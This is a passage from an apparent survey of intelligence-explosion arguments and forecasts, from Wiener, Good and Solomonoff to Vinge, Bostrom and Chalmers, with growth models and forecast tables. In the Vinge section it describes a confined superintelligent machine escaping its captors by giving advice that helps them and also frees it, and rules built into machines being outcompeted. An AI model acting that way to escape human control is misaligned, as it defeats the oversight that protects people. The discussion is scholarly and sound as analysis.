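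In another BBC talk that year, he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote". He thought it a fair reason for anxiety but didn't recommend doing anything.

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published an article in *Science* called "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". It discussed a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that had learned from experience to beat Samuel. Wiener argued that a machine can act faster than people can follow and find strategies that its programmers never foresaw, so by the time they understand what it is doing, it may be too late to stop it. He therefore recommended that people who start such a machine be quite sure that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want.

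Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later that a program's apparent intentions are always the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Wiener, because a programmer can state a purpose badly. Wiener's advice applied to any machine too fast to supervise, however far it was from human-level AI, so it didn't depend on a forecast.

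### Good's explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. In a lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he suggested that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would no longer need to work. The version that later writers quote is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It has five steps:

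1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. (This is superintelligence under another name.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
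5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The fourth step does not follow immediately from the third, since a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to improve on itself. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that, because people designed the machine, if it can improve on the best design people could produce, it can also improve on its own design. Its successor is then a better designer still, and the same reasoning applies to it. How far the series goes depends on how large each gain is, which philosophers later discussed as the amplification premise.

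Good had defined the ultraintelligent machine as far beyond any person, so he also had to explain how people could build the first one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he wrote that the main problem was probably building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, people could then build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a little more, the equivalent of the baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He thought that machine intelligence more likely than not has no ceiling. In 1965 he added that if a machine of ordinary human ability was feasible, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost only about twice as much, but he gave no evidence for this estimate.

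His predicted dates changed over time. In 1959 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

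Good's 1965 paper opens with its practical conclusion: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The five steps don't support this without two further assumptions, that humanity faces dangers it can't overcome with its own intelligence and that the machine will help rather than add to them. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, attributes the first assumption to the Cold War and to Good's wartime experience, when computing machines had helped to defeat a mortal enemy.

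In 1959 Good had made a separate case for starting early, and it has held up better. He suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a critical size, in which case people would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. In his view, whether the result was utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

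Late in life Good reversed his famous sentence. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, it asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who was writing a book about AI. According to Barrat, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. The only evidence for this reversal is this unpublished biography, but Barrat quotes it directly and it is hard to misread.

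Good was thus the first to conclude from this argument both that people must build the machine soon and that building it would probably destroy them. In the passages Barrat quotes, Good does not retract his claim that machines would design better machines. He changed his mind about what rival governments would do. In 1962 he had wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he joked, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and presumably decide to connect to each other.

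### Thinking faster in order to build faster

Good did not say how quickly the explosion would go. A later argument gives it a timetable by assuming that AI systems design the processors they run on. Chalmers quotes a compact version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Then AI systems as good as those engineers take over the work, and each doubling still takes two years of the designer's own thinking time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months:

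2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each term covers half the remaining distance to four, so the total gets arbitrarily close to four years but never passes it. After ten doublings, the designers think 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and less than a day and a half of the four years is left. The infinitely many remaining doublings would all have to happen in that time.

Writers usually credit this argument to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, but the model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) is based on money. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Then

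d*c*/d*t* = *R*·*x*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A*·*c*

In the first equation, spending at the rate *R* adds artificial researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173 so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years. For any positive *R*, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time.

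If *R* is 1, each year's budget would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community, and infinity comes after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget, it comes after 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, after 21.5. Spending a hundred times less therefore delays it by only 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then, but he expected falling prices to reduce that to $100 million by 2025. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, the infinity would come 11 years later, in about 2036. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for a hundredfold increase. He also assumed that somebody would first find a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take from 1 to 50 years.

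Solomonoff worried about the pace of technological change. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, rockets, nuclear power, fusion bombs, lasers and computers all arriving in one year. People had handled nuclear energy badly even with many years to think about it. His main suggestion was to use the intelligent machines themselves to explain new technologies and predict the social effects of adopting them. That would help only if the machines were already reliable when the rapid change began.

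When a model of something physical produces infinity, it usually means that the model no longer applies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows where this one fails. A finite number of generations of machines, each with a finite gain, can't add up to infinity, so the model needs infinitely many generations in a finite time. The time from one generation to the next, which Ord calls the generation time, must therefore shrink towards zero. But people or machines still have to make and install the new chips, which always takes some time.

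The size of the explosion depends on the shortest possible time between doublings. If no doubling can take less than a year, the series becomes 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, and after ten years computers are 512 times as fast, compared with 32 times at the old pace. That is fast progress, but of a familiar kind. If the shortest time is one month, the first five doublings take just under four years, and from then on speed multiplies by about 4,000 every year. Speed stays finite in both cases, though the second would be an explosion by any ordinary standard.

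The robotics researcher Hans Moravec found that infinitely many generations of machines could fit into a finite time even without regular doubling of speed. As Ord reports the result, the *n*th generation need only be faster than the first by a little more than a factor of *n* log *n* and some even slower-growing terms. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast, the generations take 2, 2/4, 2/9 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, they take 2, 2/2, 2/3 years and so on, and the total grows without limit. A minimum generation time rules out infinitely many generations in a finite time, however fast the machines become.

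The laws of physics also limit how fast any computer can be. Chalmers accepts this but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limit. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) similarly argues that present computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching them would still transform the world. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known promoter of the idea of a technological singularity, also doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

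Chalmers separates this speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. In the speed argument, the designers keep the abilities of ordinary engineers but have more and more time to think. Bostrom calls a mind with human abilities and much higher speed "weak superintelligence".

### Vinge's thirty years

In 1983, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, began using "singularity" to mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* made the term famous. In it, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement in hardware. He named calendar years because a critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results in thirty years.

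Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from a single computer, a large network, people closely linked to computers, or improvements to human biology. He also expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts. In that case, the first intelligent machines would appear only when hardware was already much more powerful than a brain, and they might surpass humans very quickly.

Vinge didn't think anyone could prevent this. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also doubted that the machine could be safely confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely think of helpful advice that would also lead to escape.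 He thought rules built into the machine would be little better, since rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

Vinge thought people could still influence how superhuman intelligence began. He favoured intelligence amplification, which means using computers to extend people's abilities so that people remain part of whatever becomes superhuman. He suggested projects that researchers could begin immediately, such as letting teams of a person and a computer enter chess tournaments. He expected superhuman intelligence in 12 to 37 years and thought this work was worth starting, but he saw no point in working on control of the machines because he thought it was hopeless. He quoted Good's condition that the machine be docile, and gave the same reason for pessimism that Good would give five years later.

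### Turning a hardware trend into a date

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. People have since used "Moore's law" for several trends, including the density of components on a chip, the speed of the chip, and the computing power that a dollar buys. Density and speed rose together for decades. Bostrom recommended using computing power per dollar, because forecasters need to know how much computing a project can afford, and engineers can increase computing power by adding processors as well as by making them faster.

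A date also requires a starting machine, a doubling time and an estimate of how much computing the brain does. If the starting machine performs *C* operations a second, the brain performs *B*, and computing power doubles every *d* years, then

years to wait = *d* × log₂(*B*/*C*)

The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the machine from the brain.

Three estimates of *B* had the most influence. Moravec compared the human retina with programs for robot vision and judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work. He judged the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴. Bostrom accepted this as a lower figure and calculated a higher one by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each (the junctions through which neurons signal), 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. He rounded the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷,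 to 10¹⁷. Kurzweil's main figure in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) was 10¹⁶.

The first two figures differ mostly because of a disagreement about redundancy. Many neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. An engineer who understood what a group of a thousand neurons does might replace it with something much simpler, as Moravec had done for the retina. Bostrom's higher figure is based on simulating every neuron separately.

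Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Moravec's figure is 67 times as large, so reaching it takes about 6.1 doublings. If speed doubles every 12 months, computers reach it in 6.1 years, around the start of 2004. If speed doubles every 18 months, they reach it in 9.1 years, early in 2007. Bostrom's published range was 2004 to 2008. The table gives the same calculation for all three estimates, with the year in which a machine on the TOP500 list, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, first reached each figure.

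| Estimate of the brain's rate, operations per second | Doublings needed from 1997 | Date if doubling takes 12 months | Date if doubling takes 18 months | First supercomputer to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2005 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 12.7 | 2010 | 2017 | 2011 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's higher figure) | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2018 |

Bostrom himself gave 2015 and 2024 for the higher figure, which is what the formula yields with the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

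Forecasters found this method attractive because even large mistakes about the brain change the predicted date relatively little. A hundredfold error is 6.6 doublings, so it moves the date by less than seven years at the faster rate and by ten at the slower. That hardly matters for a claim about the next century. Bostrom made the same point, saying that a tenfold error would add three to five years.

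However, an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power has little effect on the predicted date only if the trend is fast. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and at that pace a hundredfold error shifts the date by about 27 years. He also needed the cost to fall a thousandfold, which he expected to take forty years. If it halved every 18 months, as Bostrom assumed, the fall would take fifteen years, and Solomonoff's date would be 2000 instead of 2025. If the trend stops before computers match the brain's estimated power, it gives no date.

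### What came on time, and what did not

These calculations were good forecasts of the speed of the world's fastest computer. Every entry in the last column of the table falls between the two dates beside it. From the end of 1997 to the middle of 2018, the record speed doubled about every 15 months, which is in the middle of Bostrom's range.

Other hardware forecasts did worse, including one that relied on a manufacturer's plan instead of the trend. In 2000 Bostrom added a postscript saying that progress seemed slightly ahead of schedule, because IBM was planning a machine of over 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 2005. In October 2005 the record was 2.6 × 10¹⁴, and no machine reached 10¹⁵ until 2008.

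Prices were harder to predict than records. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach his 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s, and by 2020 a graphics card for under a thousand dollars could do roughly that, counting the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁶ operations per second at about the same time, which was too optimistic by a factor of around a hundred. By his own method, this error means a delay of some years, but only if the trend continues.

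Bostrom was less sure of the trend than his dates suggest. In 1997 he thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012. Silicon technology as it then existed would reach its physical limit in about 2007, but the industry had got past such limits before, moving from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, and several replacements were already in development. Beyond 2012, forecasters would have to rely on what was physically feasible, and they could not infer from that when anyone would achieve it. Money could also limit progress, since a new chip factory already cost over $2 billion and research spending could not keep rising forever.

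Bostrom's two dates for the higher brain figure, 2015 and 2024, are both later than 2012, so by his own standard the trend could not support them. Supercomputers kept to the schedule anyway. His worry was partly justified. The clock speeds of ordinary processors nearly stopped rising around 2005, and most later growth came from running more processors in parallel. Supercomputer progress has also slowed, with the leading machine doubling in power about every 20 months between 2018 and late 2024.

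### The missing programs

The first supercomputer passed Moravec's figure in 2005, but nobody had human-level AI by then. Chalmers concluded from the history of the field that the largest obstacle was software. In 2010 he thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he didn't consider hardware trends a good guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 2005 had doubted both that hardware trends could support this argument and that human-level AI was only decades away. Hofstadter later became much less confident in these doubts, and said in a 2023 interview that large language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs.

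Bostrom had argued instead that AI made little progress in the 1970s and 1980s because researchers had only about as much computing power as an insect has. According to Moravec's account, which Bostrom relied on, military money gave researchers access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but by the late 1980s they were using $10,000 workstations. Computing got cheaper about as fast as budgets shrank, so the power available to an AI project stayed at around a million instructions a second for decades. If weak hardware caused the past failures, they were no reason to expect further failure once hardware improved.

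Later events fit parts of both accounts. The neural network that did so well on the ImageNet photographs in 2012 learned by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. The method was decades old, and the main change was the increase in data and computing power, which supports Bostrom and Moravec. But Bostrom had written in 1998 that backpropagation didn't scale well beyond a few thousand neurons, and he expected the software to come from neuroscience, in perhaps fifteen years. He was right about the hardware but had not identified the method that would use it.

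The calculation also leaves out the computing needed to find the program. The brain's computing rate indicates only what it might take to run a mind, and the search or training that produces the program may require far more. The biological-anchors forecast of 2020 tried to include this. If that computing is left out, the year in which a computer matches the brain is at most a rough guide to when human-level AI could begin to be practical.

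The table below sets the main forecasts beside the record as it stood in October 2026.

| Forecast | What the forecaster expected | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that designs better ones and speeds up all of science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Missed |
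| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machines with a hundred times the capacity of the world's computer scientists | About 2036, if the theory was ready | Still open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity | By 2021 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2030 | Still open |

Yudkowsky had stopped endorsing his date, and the hardware argument behind it, long before 2021. Others kept using the method after he stopped. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) combined Solomonoff's argument with projections from the chip maker Nvidia and predicted that the necessary conditions for runaway progress would exist by 2023. Its fallback, if other kinds of AI failed, was to simulate brains at faster than their natural speed, but in 2023 nobody could simulate a whole human brain at any speed.

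Every date in the table that has passed was too early. This is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but a weaker reason to reject the claim that human-level AI will arrive within a century. Good gave his hundred years in 1959, so that part of his forecast runs until 2059. Three of the four failed dates are also Good's, so the failures are not independent.

Bostrom claimed less than many of his readers supposed. He said in his abstract that he would outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that there was also a case against, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent, though he still thought people should take the possibility seriously. His calculations were compatible with that probability because he had calculated dates only for the hardware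 and had offered what he called "a wild guess" for the neuroscience on which the software would depend.

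## 2008–2013: the argument written out as premises, and the objections to each

Bostrom had calculated dates for the hardware and guessed at the rest. Chalmers did nearly the reverse in 2010. He committed himself to few dates and wrote the argument out as premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to name the premise they thought false. There are three:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
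2. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI of that kind, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. His threshold for human-level AI is lower than most, since it requires only the intelligence of an average person. He defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets Searle's objection aside.

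"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build further ones, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a deliberate ban. The definition has to be this narrow because if any obstacle counted as a defeater, the conclusion that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters would be true whatever happened.

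In 2010 Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He framed his premises more cautiously, in centuries rather than decades, because every route to AI had proved harder than its pioneers expected. He thought a claim about centuries was still close enough to the present to be interesting.

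If "surprised" means a 10 percent chance by 2040 and "over one half" means 55 percent by 2100, then more than four fifths of the chance of human-level AI by 2100 falls after 2040. A fifteen-year safety programme begun in 2010 would have ended in 2025, and one begun a decade later would have ended in 2035. By these estimates, the delay would have mattered only if human-level AI arrived between those dates, which had a probability below 10 percent.

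The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the article, and Chalmers replied to them in 2012. By his count, about seven commentators rejected the idea outright, but only three of them discussed his premises in detail.

### Copying a brain

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with the emulation argument. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be human-level AI. Whole brain emulation means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

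The older objections of Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus barely weaken the argument, because it does not require an ordinary computer. To reject the first step, a critic would have to hold that something non-physical affects what the brain does and that nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim.

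The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tried to prove that ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence by arguing that ordinary computers can never create machines of a mathematically more powerful class. Chalmers replied that the proof confuses intelligence with computational class. If people are no more powerful than a Turing machine in this sense, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class despite large differences in intelligence, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the top of it.

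Other commentators objected that AI would lack something essential. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that it would lack understanding, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that it would lack a body in a rich environment. Chalmers answered that builders could give it a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. That would take more resources but would not change the argument.

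The claim that people will be able to emulate a brain "before long" is harder to defend because it concerns feasibility. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap that divided the work into three tasks. The first is to scan a preserved brain finely enough to see its connections, probably by cutting it into extremely thin slices. The second is to turn the images into a working model, using software that traces every cell and infers how it behaves. The third is to run the model on a computer.

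The last task is the easiest to quantify. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses the roadmap's estimates of how many operations it takes to simulate one neuron for one second. A very simple model takes about 1,000, a model with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million, and a model that divides each neuron into many compartments takes a thousand to ten thousand times more than that. Simulating a brain of 10¹¹ neurons would therefore take about 10¹⁴, 10¹⁷ and 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, respectively. El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in late 2024, performs nearly 2 × 10¹⁸. It is fast enough for the first two kinds of model but about 70 to 700 times too slow for the third.

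Scanning is much further behind. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, roughly a millionth of the volume of a human brain. The map includes more than 500 million connections, and the project published it with recordings of activity in many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos.

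A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. Four decades after biologists mapped the roundworm's wiring, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. In 2024, however, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's wiring diagram with very simple neurons, stimulated the ones that detect sugar, and correctly predicted many of the neurons that control feeding. In late 2025, researchers ran a model of an entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from average data on mouse brains, so it reproduces no particular mouse and is not an emulation in the sense the argument requires. As of 2026, nobody has emulated a mouse brain, and a human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons.

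The slow progress does not refute Chalmers, because he allowed centuries for emulation. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied that scientists would probably simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates were guesses rather than science.

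Emulation that took three centuries would satisfy Chalmers's premise but would come too late to support the claim that human-level AI will arrive within one. Emulation is therefore good evidence that human-level AI is eventually feasible. The argument for arrival within a century requires either faster progress in neuroscience than Chalmers assumed or a different route to human-level AI.

### Repeating evolution

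The second support is the evolutionary argument. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. The usual comparison is with aircraft, because birds showed that heavy things could fly long before people built machines that did.

Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. Suppose a billion planets have life. Perhaps half of them produce a civilisation if intelligence evolves easily, and only one does if it takes extraordinary luck. Either way, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. So the fact that it evolved here does not seem to show that it was easy. This is an observation selection effect, meaning the evidence had to look this way for anyone to be there to see it.

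Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. According to one rule, the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the example, the easy hypothesis has 500 million civilisations and the hard one has one, so the rule favours easy evolution by 500 million to one. This restores the evolutionary argument, but it does so before considering any evidence from evolutionary history, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will find this objectionable.

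Under the main rival rules, the evidence has to come from the details of evolution on Earth. The best evidence is that some animals evolved intelligence independently. Octopuses and crows last shared an ancestor when animals resembled flatworms, and observers could have existed on a planet where octopuses were not intelligent. Shulman notes that human intelligence might still be a fluke, either because the step from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee to the human level is very rare, or because the common ancestor's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to extend. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many, but not all, of the particular ways intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve.

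Even if intelligence evolved easily, engineers might struggle to build it. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways to argue from evolution's success to that of engineers. One is that if blind evolution produced intelligence, the problem can't be very difficult, so clever people will solve it. But this relies on confidence in researchers' ability, which needs separate support, and anyone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

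Alternatively, researchers could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed from the number of neurons alive at any time. About 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and they raised this to 10²⁵ to include all other animals. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution within a year would take up to 10⁴⁴ operations a second with the most detailed neuron model. With the simplest model, the requirements they list imply about 10³⁴, although they give the lower figure as 10³¹. The fastest computer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Computing power had recently taken about 6.7 years to grow tenfold, so a century of growth at that rate would reach only 10³¹.

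Engineers could use far less computation than evolution did, since most of evolution had nothing to do with intelligence. They don't need to reinvent the immune system, and they can select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and the conclusion depends on that number.

Chalmers accepted most of this. In 2012 he wrote that the emulation argument should be primary and the evolutionary argument secondary, since one sound argument is enough. This was a reasonable concession, but it means the first premise depends mainly on the slower of his two routes. In 2010 he had also named machine learning as a method that might succeed, but he didn't build an argument on it.

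### Methods that can be extended

The extension premise is that AI above the human level will follow soon after the first human-level AI. Chalmers supports it with the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If such a method produces human-level AI, an improved version will soon produce AI above that level.

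Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be extended to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction is one, because parents can't refine it to produce geniuses. Emulation is not clearly extendible either, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. The emulation argument, which best supports the first premise, therefore gives little direct support to the second. Chalmers expects emulation to help indirectly, since emulated researchers could run on fast hardware or in large groups, and emulations could be used to study how thinking works.

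Machine learning fits the definition much better. Since 2012 researchers have repeatedly produced more capable systems by training similar networks with more data, more computing power and better algorithms. This doesn't prove that the next improvement will work, but if a method reached human level after years of steady gains, it would be a surprising coincidence if the gains stopped right there.

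Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method can be extended without limit. In his *Introduction* to the symposium, Awret (2012) adds that McDermott thought hardware advances too irregular to count on. Chalmers replied that the premise requires only a small extension, from the human level to slightly above it, and that later systems would invent their own new methods. A critic would then have to claim that human intelligence is at or near the limit of what is possible, or of what humans can build. Chalmers thought both claims implausible but not absurd.

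### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers turns Good's claim that better designers would produce still better designers into the amplification premise. AI₁ is the first machine above the human level, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If every machine can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same ratio, intelligence eventually passes any finite level. With a gain of 10 percent per generation, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point after 49 generations.

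The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system whose first generation people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers gave an example of how it might fail. Suppose that a 10 percent gain yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total is

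1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

After three generations the machines are about 18 percent above the starting point, and further generations never take them past about 21 percent. They would be better than the best human engineers, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

Intelligence can rise without limit even if each generation of machines gains less than the last. Suppose the first gain is 10 percent, and the following gains are a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on. The total has no ceiling, but the machines need more than 600 generations to double their starting level. In practice, growth this slow might look the same as a ceiling for a very long time, so showing that intelligence has no ceiling would not show that it will explode.

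McDermott raised this objection in his commentary, pointing out that ever smaller increases can converge to a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each step must be at least δ. This reply is logically correct but, as Chalmers acknowledged, it only moves the disagreement to whether real machines could keep taking steps of that size.

His positive evidence is weak. He observes that small differences in ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design, since Turing designed the computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. But being first to an invention makes the difference look larger than it is. Emil Post, an American logician, described nearly the same machine as Turing in 1936, so without Turing the idea would probably just have arrived somewhat later.

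A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Since training teachers is one kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody actually expects. Chalmers suggested that the proportionality thesis probably fails for teaching because a pupil's brain can absorb only so much. AI design may be different, since each generation can change the system that does the learning. The parody shows that the form of Good's argument isn't convincing without separate evidence for the proportionality thesis.

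Thorstad, a philosopher who later criticised Chalmers's argument at length, thinks the evidence is against constant returns, partly because good ideas in most fields become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is a serious objection, but it does not settle the matter, because the number and quality of researchers would also grow in an intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

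Chalmers argued that even if machines soon reach a limit on intelligence, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagined a system that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Whatever one calls such a system, its effects would be close to those of superintelligence.

Intelligence need not be a single quantity, as the reply to Kevin Kelly's objection showed. Chalmers's argument requires one ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at building systems with that same ability. Increasing this ability must also improve others that people care about, such as scientific ability. He thought this connection more plausible for science than for wisdom or happiness. If it fails, there could be an explosion in programming ability that leaves much of the world unchanged.

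None of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers was mildly disappointed, because he suspected that the success of his argument depended largely on it.

### Three kinds of growth

Later writers often put the question in the form of an equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *k*·*I*ʳ

Here *I* is the level of intelligence, or of whichever ability matters, and *k* sets the pace at the start. The exponent *r* determines how strongly the present level speeds up further progress. If *I* starts at 1 and *r* is not 1, the solution is

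*I*(*t*) = [1 + (1 − *r*)*kt*]^(1/(1 − *r*))

If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. The table gives the level over time when growth starts at 10 percent a year.

| Exponent | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 18 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4 |
| *r* = 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 100 | Infinite |

Below 1, the level rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At 1, every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. A real process would not reach infinity, because of the minimum time between generations that Ord describes, but it could still go very far before that limit slowed it.

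All three cases look much alike for the first five years. Anyone who waits for clear signs of an explosion would have to either measure the growth very precisely or accept that the signs will become clear only when little time is left.

### An estimate for AI research

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to replace the guess about returns with an estimate. They work with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In their scenario, an AI company has just fully automated its research by replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more hardware, so all further progress must come from better software.

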